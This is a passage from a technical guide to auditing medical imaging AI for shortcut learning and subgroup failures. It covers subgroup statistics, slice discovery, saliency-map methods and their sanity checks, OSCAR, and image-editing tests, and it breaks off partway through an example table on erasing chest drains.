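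Small subgroups can also produce implausible results. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compared AI models with experienced intensive care doctors and grouped the films by image quality. When the doctors looked for signs of pneumothorax, their average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.773 on good films and 0.986 on poor ones. Doctors are unlikely to read poor films so much better than good ones, and the paper advises caution because few films in each group showed a pneumothorax.

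Testing many subgroups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 independent subgroups at the usual 5% significance level, and the model performs equally well in all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significantly different. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, would lower the threshold for each test to 0.25%. This prevents most false alarms but makes real failures in small groups harder to detect.

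Liu and colleagues avoid this dilemma by treating subgroup analysis as exploratory. The auditor uses it to find groups that may be at high risk, then checks each finding in a large enough sample. This is sensible for a safety audit because following up a false lead only wastes some labelling time, while overlooking a real failure could lead to a patient's death. The auditor should still report how many groups were tested, including those with no gap, so that readers can judge how surprising the worst result is.

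Before running the model on new films for the confirmatory test, the auditor writes down how the group is defined, the operating point, the performance measure and the number of cases. Reusing the original films would be circular, because the auditor picked the group after seeing the model fail on them. If there aren't enough new cases, the audit report should give the interval and list the failure as a risk that nobody has ruled out.

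### Pneumonia detection in men and women

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, used a balanced test set to compare a model's performance between the sexes. They set aside 1,000 of 26,684 public chest films for testing before they trained the model. These included 250 films with pneumonia and 250 without it for each sex, so a difference in prevalence couldn't explain a gap. They trained the network five times from different random starting points, averaged the scores, and used the same operating point for all patients.

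They then trained a second version to reduce any gap. They included equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia in every batch of training images, and penalised internal features that revealed the patient's sex.

| Measure | Men, original | Women, original | Men, retrained | Women, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia cases found, of 250 | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
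| False positives, of 250 | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

The original model found pneumonia about equally often in both sexes but raised more false alarms for women, which could lead to unnecessary scans, antibiotics or hospital admissions. In practice, far fewer than half of patients have pneumonia, so there would be more false alarms. If 5% of 1,000 men and 5% of 1,000 women had pneumonia, the same error rates would produce about 209 false alarms for men and 277 for women.

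The evidence for a gap is moderate. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC runs from 0.002 to 0.091, and for the difference in false-positive rates from 0.6 to 14.5 percentage points. Both intervals barely exclude zero, and the researchers compared several measures without setting a formal hypothesis in advance. All the films also came from one collection. Other hospitals would need to repeat the test before anyone could treat the gap as a general property of the model.

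It's even less clear that retraining helped. The difference in AUC fell from 0.045 to 0.026, but the new interval includes both zero and the original 0.045. The gap in detected pneumonia cases widened from 5 to 14 because nearly all the improvement went to men. Haupt and colleagues point out that whether this is acceptable depends on the intended use. Missed cases may matter more in screening, while false alarms may matter more where they lead directly to treatment.

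The audit also doesn't show that the model used sex as a shortcut. Heat maps of the network's activity suggested that it gave slightly less weight to the lungs in women, perhaps because of breast shadows or differences in body shape. Haupt and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since they didn't alter the images to test it. Overlying tissue might also make healthy lungs harder to read, which would be a difference in difficulty rather than a shortcut.

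### Tumour grade as a baseline

Subgroup tests can also show how much a model adds to what doctors already know. Some pathology models are designed to predict biomarkers, such as gene mutations that guide cancer treatment, from microscope images of a tumour. Laboratories normally detect these biomarkers with molecular tests. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined such models in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in Nature Biomedical Engineering in 2026.

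The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* describes an analysis of more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. The researchers divided the samples into strata, groups with the same value of a feature that might be confounding the model's predictions. Accuracy fell substantially when they tested only high-grade breast cancers, for example, or only tumours with a particular DNA repair fault.

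When all the cases in a subgroup share a feature, the model cannot use that feature to tell them apart. Tumour grade, for example, describes how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope, and a model that recognised only grade would do no better than chance among high-grade tumours. Performance within a subgroup could also fall partly because its tumours are harder to read.

The university's example is BRAF, a gene mutated in some cancers. In colorectal cancer, BRAF mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), which results from faulty DNA repair. A model can therefore predict a BRAF mutation from the visual signs of MSI. The ASCO Post's *Research Suggests AI Pathology Models May Take Unreliable 'Shortcuts'* quotes the researchers' warning that such a model could have a high AUC and still mislead doctors, because the two biomarkers call for different treatments.

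MSI is part of the tumour's biology, unlike surgical ink or a scanner's signature, but it is still a shortcut when the model is supposed to detect BRAF mutations. The patients at risk are those with a BRAF mutation but no MSI, like the untreated collapses in the chest example, and those with MSI but no BRAF mutation, like the healthy patients with drains.

The researchers also compared the models with predictions based on tumour grade alone. On certain tasks, the models reached just over 80%, while grade alone reached about 75%. The University of Warwick calls these figures accuracy scores but doesn't say exactly how the researchers calculated them. A doctor who already knows the grade might not gain five points by using the model, because the model's output may largely reproduce the grade. To measure the gain, an auditor would compare predictions from grade alone with predictions from grade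 and the model's output, using patients who weren't in the training data.

### Finding subgroups automatically

Reviewing errors by hand is slow, and the reviewer may miss a pattern. Slice discovery software searches for groups of similar images on which a model performs badly. ("Slice" is another word for subgroup.)

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the pneumothorax cases. They used k-means, a standard method that sorts items into a chosen number of clusters, to divide the images into two to five clusters based on the network's internal features. They then picked out pairs of clusters with very different error rates, ignoring clusters of 100 images or fewer. Only 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had drains, against 84% in the low-error cluster, so a reviewer comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the drains. On the MURA films, though, the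 clusters hardly separated the known subgroups, with hardware appearing in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate method with three steps:

1. Embed the images. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that similar images have similar numbers. The network has learned from images paired with text, such as chest films and their reports, and it can place phrases on the same scale.
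2. Cluster the images by appearance and error. The software looks for groups of images that resemble one another and on which the model makes the same kind of mistake.
3. Describe each group. The software subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which leaves what is unusual about the group, and picks the closest phrase from a prepared list.

For the second step, the software estimates how well an image fits group j by multiplying four terms:

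Fit = P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here z is the embedding, y the true label and ŷ the model's prediction. P(j) is the share of images in group j, and the other terms are how likely the image's embedding, label and prediction are within that group. The software adjusts the groups until they fit all the images as well as possible. Raising γ makes the images in each group more alike in their type of error but less alike in appearance. The method needs only predictions from the model, so an auditor with black-box access can use it.

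To find out how often such methods work, the researchers created 1,235 test cases with known failures, using everyday photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The failures involved rare subgroups, wrong labels, or a feature correlated with the diagnosis, as chest drains are with pneumothorax. Domino identified the failing subgroup in 36% of the test cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. An auditor who relied on Domino alone would have missed the failing subgroup in the other 64%.

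The 36% covers all three kinds of data. For chest films, the researchers counted how many of the ten images that best fitted a discovered group belonged to the failing subgroup. The average was 7.65 with embeddings learned from films and reports, compared with 6.95 for the best embeddings learned from images alone. These results came from simulated models that made random errors outside the failing subgroup. A real model may have several weaknesses at once, which makes the search harder.

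Domino did less well with correlated features, the case that matters most for finding shortcuts. On everyday photographs, its clustering did worse than sorting the images into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. On chest films, the diagnostic model's own internal features worked about as well as the specially trained embeddings. Eyuboglu and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a model that relies on a feature probably keeps information about it. An auditor looking for shortcuts should therefore start by sorting the errors, as in the manual review, and use the model's internal features if the developer will provide them.

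The automatic descriptions need checking too. In everyday photographs, the software's first phrase was the right name or a synonym in about 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure. For medical images, the researchers gave only examples. They also warn that such a tool could give people a false sense of security about failures it didn't find.

More recent work tries to find subgroups that the records and embeddings miss. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues that clustering by embeddings can overlook them because training encourages networks to ignore variation that doesn't help with the task. Small differences in how a film was taken may therefore leave little trace in the embedding, even when they cause errors. The paper instead analyses the spectral domain, which represents an image as a mixture of coarse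 and fine patterns. Its argument is more convincing for poor image quality than for shortcuts, because a network that uses a scanner's signature to make a diagnosis hasn't learned to ignore that signature.

Several training methods can improve a model's performance in the subgroup where it does worst, but they generally assume the developer already has some idea of what the subgroups are. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents CAPRA, a method meant to expose subgroups when the information needed to define them is missing or incomplete. An auditor could treat the groups it finds like those from an error review, by having a clinician look at the images, label the suspected feature and test it on new films.

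## Reading saliency maps and checking them

An error review starts from the model's wrong answers, so it can only indirectly reveal correct answers reached for the wrong reasons. An auditor can make a saliency map for any prediction, including a correct one. The map scores each region of the image by its estimated influence on the output. If the map for a correctly diagnosed pneumonia is brightest over a letter in the corner of the X-ray, the model may have relied on that letter.

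Saliency scores are only estimates, and some popular ways of calculating them have failed simple tests. An auditor therefore has to check the maps before using them to evaluate the model.

### From a score to a heat map

The simplest maps use plain gradients, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman did in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). For each pixel xᵢ, the software calculates how fast the score S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter:

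Saliency of pixel i = |∂S / ∂xᵢ|

Training uses almost the same calculation to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the software asks about the pixels instead.

Plain gradients tend to produce speckled maps, and they show only how the score responds to very small changes in the image. Suppose a film has a letter in each of two corners, and either letter is enough to push the score to its maximum. Slightly dimming one letter doesn't change the score, so both get a gradient of zero, even though the diagnosis depends entirely on them.

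Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017) introduced a smoother method in *Grad-CAM*, and medical researchers now use it widely. It works on convolutional networks, whose later layers produce feature maps. A feature map is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM combines these grids as follows:

1. Calculate the gradient of the score with respect to every cell of every feature map.
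2. Average the gradients over the Z cells of each feature map Aᵏ to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add the results and keep the positive part: Lᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏᵢⱼ)
4. Enlarge the grid L to the size of the image and lay it over the film.

For example, suppose the last layer divides a chest film into four cells and has three feature maps, which respond to a printed letter, to white patches and to normal lung. In the letter map, the gradients of the pneumonia score are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, so the map's weight is their average, 0.4. The same averaging gives 0.1 for white patches and −0.2 for normal lung, so a response to normal lung lowers the score.

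| Cell | Letter (weight 0.4) | White patch (weight 0.1) | Normal lung (weight −0.2) | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The corner with the letter is more than five times as bright as the white patch at the bottom right.

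Step 3 discards any image feature that lowers the disease score. A marker that a hospital prints only on the films of healthy outpatients would lower the pneumonia score, so it would never appear on a pneumonia map. To look for such markers, the auditor reverses the sign of the gradients and makes a second map.

The grid is also coarse. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the last layer of a common network has 7 by 7 cells. On a film 35 cm wide, each cell covers a 5 cm square, which can easily contain both a chest drain and the edge of a collapsed lung. Software also usually rescales each map so that its brightest point is 1. Every map then has a hot spot, even if no region of the film mattered much, so the unscaled values are worth requesting.

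An auditor with black-box access can't calculate gradients but can cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the score drops:

Influence of patch r = S(x) − S(x with r covered)

Covering each 16-by-16-pixel patch in turn with a grey square takes 196 extra runs per image. A film with a grey square on it is also unlike anything in the training data, so the square itself may cause part of the drop in the model's score.

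Many newer models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate attention weights that determine how much information each patch receives from the others. Researchers often display these weights as heat maps. But attention is an intermediate step in the calculation, so a patch with a large weight may have little effect on the answer.

### Where, but not what

A saliency map can show which region of an image influenced the score, but not which property of that region mattered. If a collapsed-lung detector's map is bright at the side of the chest, the cause could be the dark band of air or a tube lying across it.

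Some shortcuts are spread across the image. In the NIH chest films, most individual regions were enough to identify the hospital. A pneumonia model that relied on the hospital's signature could therefore find it in the lungs, and its saliency maps would highlight the lungs, as a radiologist would hope.

A saliency map can highlight the right region even when the model misreads it. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) examines pairs of scans, one without contrast dye and one with it, where a model answered incorrectly from the first and correctly from the second. The attention maps for the two scans were often similar, on liver CT and on brain and breast MRI.

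### A protocol for reading the maps

Someone who browses through heat maps will usually find a few that confirm whatever they already believed. The following steps make that harder:

1. Before making any maps, ask a radiologist to outline on each film where the evidence for the disease lies. The radiologist shouldn't see the model's answers.
2. Choose the saliency method and its settings, and stick to them.
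3. Draw films at random from the correct cases as well as the errors. If there is a candidate shortcut, include films with and without it.
4. Hide the diagnosis and the model's answer, shuffle the maps, and mix in control maps taken from other patients' films. Have two readers record independently where each map is brightest.
5. Count how often this peak falls outside the outlined region. The share of peaks inside is the hit rate.
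6. Average the outlines from other films with the same finding to make an anatomical template, and calculate the hit rate of the template's own peak.
7. List the places outside the region where peaks recur, and edit the images to test whether those places matter.

The template is the step that auditors are most likely to skip. Diseases have favourite locations, so a map can score well by being bright where the disease usually is. Suppose an auditor has 200 films with pneumonia and gets these results:

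| | Template hits | Template misses |
|---|---|---|
| Map hits | 100 | 30 |
| Map misses | 24 | 46 |

The maps' hit rate is 65%, compared with 62% for the template, which is the same for every patient. On 54 films only one of the two hits, the maps on 30 and the template on 24. If they were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about half the time, so overall the maps are not measurably better than the template.

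Still, on the 76 films where the disease was in an unusual place and the template missed it, the maps hit it in 30 (39%). A map that only marked the usual location would have hit the disease in almost none of these films. The control maps from other patients indicate how many such hits to expect by chance.

The 70 peaks outside the region are the useful ones for finding shortcuts. They may be noise if they are scattered over the film, but if 50 of them are in the top left corner, the auditor has a possible shortcut to investigate.

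Saliency maps can suggest that a model relies on the wrong features. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention maps from a model that sorts chest films by urgency. They judged 63 (54.3%) acceptable and gave 31 (26.7%) the lowest grade, mostly because the maps highlighted pacemaker leads or other hardware. A hospital considering that model would have good reason to test it on films with and without devices.

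A transformer has many attention heads, each of which calculates its own set of weights. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that, on one chest film with text in the top left corner, a single head placed 34.6% of its attention on the patch containing the text, 68 times what an even spread would give. The same head favoured the corners on 123 of 200 films. Attention weights alone can't show how much this matters, because that depends on what the later layers do with the head's output. Erasing the text and running the film again would show how much the text affects the model's prediction.

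### Whether the map depends on the model

A saliency map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the trained model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and made a new map after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so if the map doesn't change a great deal, it wasn't showing what the network had learned.

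Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the first test, in which the researchers randomised the network's layers. Randomising the higher layers changed very little in the maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that produces crisp, attractive pictures, or from its hybrid with Grad-CAM. The researchers pointed out that an edge detector produces similar pictures without a trained model. A second test compared a normal network with one trained on shuffled labels, and some methods again gave similar maps for both.

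An auditor who has the model's weights can test a saliency method in an afternoon by randomizing the weights and computing the rank correlation between each film's maps before and after, for a few dozen films. A method whose maps barely change is useless for an audit. Passing the test is only weak evidence for a method, because it shows just that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) applied the test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They compared eight saliency methods with networks trained on outlined examples to locate the disease. Their measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 1 when the brightest pixels exactly match the outlined disease.

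| Disease | Eight saliency methods | Network trained to locate the disease | Methods that failed randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.024–0.224 | 0.404 | 5 of 8 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160–0.519 | 0.596 | 2 of 8 |

The researchers also checked whether the maps stayed similar when they retrained the same network or switched to another design. Most methods were less consistent than the locating networks, and every method failed at least one of the study's criteria. The locating networks were trained on outlines, so it isn't surprising that they were better at finding them. The randomisation failures are more damaging because a lack of outlined training data can't explain them.

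### How often maps agree with radiologists

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions. Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven did worse than the radiologists. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, warned that the maps weren't reliable enough to validate individual decisions, according to Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time*. Some clinics were already using them for quality assurance.

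Saliency maps from newer networks still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) tests Grad-CAM on a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a transformer, ViT-B/16. On 520 findings in the CheXpert collection, the map's peak fell inside the outlined region for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with ViT-B/16. When radiologists marked the single most representative point, it fell inside the region for 88.8%. The next table covers every outlined finding in the three collections.

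| Films | Outlined findings | DenseNet-121 hit rate | ViT-B/16 hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, the models' own source | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
| CheXpert, from Stanford | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| VinDr-CXR, from Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

The averages hide large differences between findings. DenseNet-121's peak was inside the region for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at NIH but only 5.3% of pleural thickenings in Vietnam. The heart is large and always in nearly the same place, so a template might have done nearly as well there. *XBench* (2025) found a similar pattern in seven models that match images with text. Their maps were reasonable for large, well-defined abnormalities and much worse for small or diffuse ones.

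With hit rates like these, a single map that peaks outside the region is weak evidence of a shortcut. An auditor who treated every such map as suspicious would have to investigate more than four in ten of the CheXpert findings, even with the better network.

A miss also has two possible explanations: the model may have used something outside the region, or the map may misrepresent what the model used. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows breast ultrasound images on which a transformer's highest-scoring patches lay outside the tumour, while a convolutional network's usually overlapped it. The paper attributes this to the transformer's reliance on background shortcuts, which is possible. But a transformer mixes information between patches at every layer, so a patch that started as background may carry information about the tumour by the last layer. We can't tell from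 a few images which explanation is correct.

To decide between them, researchers have to change the image region and see whether the model's answer changes. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) explains that this work has concentrated on chest X-rays because it requires a large set of expert outlines and software that can realistically edit one region, and so far both are publicly available only for chest X-rays.

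### The IIIT Hyderabad audit

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about an image, and some also supply a heat map of where the finding is. A team led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad audited the heat maps of three medical models (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Med-1.5) and one general model (LLaVA-1.5).

The team compared the maps with radiologists' outlines in three public collections and in an additional group of patients with collapsed lungs. MAIRA-2 overlapped best with the outlines, followed by MedGemma and the two LLaVA models. But none of the models beat simple anatomical templates on typical cases, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты*. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma located the finding from the image itself only on atypical cases, where it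 was far from its average position.

The ranking by overlap therefore partly reflected how well each model reproduced the usual anatomy. The two better models' maps still have some value, because a template doesn't help with atypical cases. But an average over all the cases would have been misleading about what the maps were based on.

In The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see*, Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that the models may reach a diagnosis first and then use it to place the heat map. When the team removed the diagnostic information, the maps located the disease less well. If he is right, such a map reflects the model's diagnosis more than how the model reached it.

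Two radiologists also rated maps in a study of 124 cases and preferred MedGemma's to MAIRA-2's. The researchers think a broader heat map may be more useful to a doctor, who has to look around an abnormality to judge its extent. That is a good reason for radiologists to assess maps intended for clinical display. Their preference is irrelevant to an audit, however, because they may like a map that doesn't show what determined the model's answer.

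### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Most demonstrations that saliency maps reveal shortcuts involve a shortcut that the researchers already knew about. An auditor usually doesn't have that advantage.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether three families of explanation methods, including saliency maps, would reveal a spurious signal to a user who didn't know what to look for. They planted signals such as a text tag or a blurred background in the training images to produce models known to rely on them. The methods were ineffective, especially for signals that aren't visible as distinct objects, such as the blur. Saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a planted signal when it didn't.

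*Right for the Wrong Reason* (Sun, Koch and Baumgartner, 2023) reports more encouraging results from testing six techniques on chest X-ray models with three kinds of artificial confounder. Two reliably identified the faulty models. One was SHAP, which estimates each region's contribution by comparing many versions of the image with different regions missing. The other was Attri-Net, a classifier that produces its maps as part of making the prediction.

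The two results are compatible, because a map may well change when a confounder is present without a reader noticing that anything is wrong. Sun and colleagues knew what they had added and could measure how the maps responded to it, whereas the 2022 study considered a user who did not know this.

Saliency maps are therefore most useful to an auditor for finding shortcuts that are compact and visible, such as letters, drains and rulers. A network trained to detect a specific property, like those in the COVID-19 studies, is better for finding differences in blur, contrast or scanner noise.

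### The case against relying on maps

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) make the best-known case against saliency maps in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A heat map doesn't show which feature of the bright region the model used, so the reader has to guess. People tend to assume it was the feature they would have used themselves. A doctor who sees a bright patch over a pneumonia therefore becomes more confident in the model, whether or not that confidence is justified. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation of the model's performance instead of explanations of its individual decisions.

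The experiments support critics of saliency maps on individual decisions. A sensible-looking heat map is no reason to accept a diagnosis, and an audit report shouldn't offer one as evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

But Ghassemi and colleagues' argument is weaker against using maps to generate hypotheses. If maps repeatedly highlight one corner of the film, auditors can edit that corner and check whether the model's output changes. The evidence then comes from the edited films, and the map only saves time in deciding what to test. DeGrave and colleagues did this with the COVID-19 models, whose maps highlighted the left and right markers that later proved to change the diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors examine a system as a whole, and one of them, Oakden-Rayner, used Grad-CAM in her audit of the hip fracture detector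 a year later.

Auditors who use saliency maps can still lose time on false leads or stop too soon. An auditor who finds nothing in the maps should carry out the rest of the audit as planned.

### Clustering maps with SpRAy

One person can't study thousands of maps, and a shortcut that affects one film in fifty is easy to miss in a small sample. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed sorting the maps by computer in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis or SpRAy, has four steps:

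1. Make a map for every image in a class with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and divides it among the neurons of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which links each map to its nearest neighbours and looks for sets with few links between them.
4. Look at the maps and images in each cluster and work out what they have in common.

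In a public collection of photographs, SpRAy found a cluster of horse pictures whose relevance was in a corner, where the photographer's source tag was. The classifier had been recognising the tag. Unlike most methods for finding shortcuts, SpRAy doesn't require anyone to suspect the shortcut beforehand.

A person still has to interpret the clusters, and the method gives no statistical test of whether a pattern is a shortcut or ordinary variation in where the disease appears. It also probably works best when the shortcut stays in one place, because skin images with rulers in different positions would be spread over many clusters.

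### Comparing three models with OSCAR

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) describes OSCAR, a statistical test for when the auditor already has an attribute in mind, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR compares the audited model with a reference model that predicts the disease and a third model that predicts the attribute. Both comparison models are trained on the same balanced data, in which the disease and the attribute are roughly unrelated.

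1. Make a saliency map from each of the three models for every test image.
2. Divide the images into the same set of regions, and rank the regions of each map by their average saliency.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all the images. This gives one ranking per model: R(audited), R(reference) and R(attribute).
4. Fit a straight line that predicts R(audited) from R(reference), and keep the residuals, the part the line doesn't explain. Do the same for R(attribute).
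5. Correlate the two sets of residuals: ρ = corr(e(audited), e(attribute)).

A high ρ means that where the audited model's ranking departs from the reference, it departs towards the regions that matter for predicting sex. To see which regions are responsible, the auditor standardises the residuals and multiplies them region by region:

Contribution of region r = z(audited, r) × z(attribute, r)

The researchers tested OSCAR on models that detect fluid around the lungs. Of the 10,000 training films, 4,975 came from women with fluid, 4,975 from men without it, 25 from women without it and 25 from men with it. The correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 with one network design and between 0.76 and 0.80 with another. The correlation fell towards zero as the researchers made the training data more balanced. A similar experiment with Alzheimer's disease and sex on brain MRI gave a correlation of 0.89.

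OSCAR was less successful at locating the chest shortcut. The contributions were spread over much of the film. Achara and colleagues mention breast tissue as a possible reason but warn that the models' behavior may not have an explanation that makes sense to people. They also tried to repair the models by using the contributions to damp the networks' features in shortcut regions and boost them in disease regions. On photographs of faces, this raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 20.8% to 74.8% with one network design. On chest films, accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 25.9% to 30.3% with that design and fell from 34.6% to 33.4% with the other.

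The test's p-values also need caution because they will tend to be too small. They come from shuffling the regions at random, which treats each region as independent, but Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid, so neighbouring regions have similar values. The confidence intervals are less prone to this problem because they come from resampling whole images.

The practical obstacles are larger. The auditor needs the model's weights, enough balanced data to train two more networks, and images aligned well enough that a given region shows the same anatomy on each film. The result also can't be more reliable than the saliency maps it is based on.

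### Shortcut groups

Because OSCAR combines all the images into one ranking, it can miss a shortcut that appears in different places on different films. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) therefore apply the same comparison to each image separately. For each image, they make a shortcut map from the regions that the audited model shares with the attribute model and a task map from the regions it shares with the reference model. They then use an algorithm called non-negative matrix factorisation to describe each pair of maps as a mixture of a few recurring patterns (normally eight), which they call shortcut groups.

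The groups can help an auditor decide which images to review. The researchers measured each group's error rate on half the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth contained well over a fifth of the errors on every dataset they tried.

To test whether the maps had identified regions that mattered, the researchers covered an eighth of each image and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups. If the audited model relied on something in the shortcut regions, covering them should narrow the gap. The table gives the gap in percentage points for the medical datasets, calculated from the published changes. The suspected attribute was sex for the chest X-rays, hospital for the lymph node tissue and image source for the moles.

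| Images and network | Nothing covered | Shortcut regions covered | Task regions covered | Random regions covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films, convolutional | 41.4 | 35.5 | 46.8 | 35.7 |
| Chest films, transformer | 36.9 | 29.6 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Lymph node tissue, convolutional | 39.8 | 49.5 | 54.4 | 41.7 |
| Lymph node tissue, transformer | 31.6 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 35.9 |
| Moles, convolutional | 25.0 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 40.2 |
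| Moles, transformer | 38.2 | 34.5 | 34.2 | 36.7 |

Only the transformer for chest films gave the expected result. Covering its shortcut regions narrowed the gap by about 7 points, while covering random regions widened it by 23. With the convolutional network, covering random regions worked just as well. On the lymph node images, covering the shortcut regions widened the gap more than covering random regions did. Achara and colleagues suggest that staining and scanner differences are spread through the whole image, so there is no particular region to cover. They also acknowledge that covered images are unlike those the networks were trained on, which makes the results hard to interpret.

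The shortcut maps are easy to misread because a region can be bright either when both models ranked it higher than the reference model would predict or when both ranked it lower. An auditor who sees a bright shoulder should check the original saliency maps before concluding that the shoulder influenced either model.

Both OSCAR and the shortcut groups test one recorded attribute at a time. An auditor with a long list of candidate attributes would have to repeat the procedure for each one, so it makes sense to use it only for those that already rank high on utility and detectability. The published experiments also used training data with strong, deliberately created imbalances.

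## Editing the image to see whether the output changes

If a saliency map highlights a chest drain, the auditor can erase the drain from the X-ray and run the model again. If the score falls and nothing else in the image has changed, the drain was one of the causes of the original score. The map alone can't establish this because it only estimates influence. Comparing patients with and without drains can't either, because the two groups differ in other ways, such as how much of the lung has collapsed. Editing compares two versions of the same X-ray, just as the study of surgical ink compared images of the same mole with and without ink.

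Most edits need only black-box access to the model. The main difficulty is changing one feature without altering the others, which gets harder as the edits progress from a black rectangle to an image redrawn by a generative model.

### Covering the disease, then everything else

The simplest edit is to hide the part of the image where the disease would be. If the AUC stays well above 0.5, something elsewhere in the image predicts the diagnosis. The auditor can then show the model only the part that was hidden. A model that relies on signs of the disease should do almost as well as on the whole image.

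Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues tried both in *Mask of truth* (2024), using 93,203 frontal chest X-rays from a hospital in Spain. Networks trained and tested with a black rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUC of 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple classifier that used only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray reached 0.60, so those three facts probably don't account for all of the networks' performance.

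For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on complete films did better with the lungs covered than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, their AUC was near or below chance for three of the conditions, including pneumonia.

Part of this can be explained without assuming that the model uses shortcuts. Fluid around the lungs collects at their edges and an enlarged heart lies between them, so a mask that covers only the lungs can leave signs of both visible. A film showing only the lungs is also unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers included a margin around the lungs, the AUC recovered almost to its value on complete films. Pneumonia is harder to explain this way because it is in the lungs themselves, yet the AUC for it stayed above chance until the mask covered the whole film.

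The test can also provide evidence that a model relies on the right part of an image. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on whole photographs of the back of the eye had an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.78 for networks given only the disc and 0.44 for networks given photographs with a rectangle over the disc.

Covering the organ with a rectangle is safer than masking its exact outline, because the outline preserves the organ's size and shape, which may be enough to reveal the diagnosis. It also helps to have a radiologist read some of the covered films, as a radiology resident did for Sourget and colleagues, because a model that detects disease a person can still see is not using a shortcut.

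Training a new network on covered images shows whether the uncovered part contains a usable shortcut, but not whether the model being audited uses it. To find that out, the auditor has to run that model on covered images.

### Erasing and inserting a drain

A drain, a ruler or a printed letter has clear edges, so the auditor can remove it without hiding half the film. For each film, the auditor records the paired change in score:

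Change in film i = S(edited film i) − S(original film i)

The auditor reports the average change in the model's output and the flip rate, which is the share of films for which the model's answer changes at the operating point. Both measures need a control edit, in which the auditor uses the same tool to erase a strip of the same size and shape from a part of the film without a drain.

Here are five invented films of collapsed lungs with drains, with an operating point of 0.50.

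| Film | Original score | Drain erased | Control strip erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
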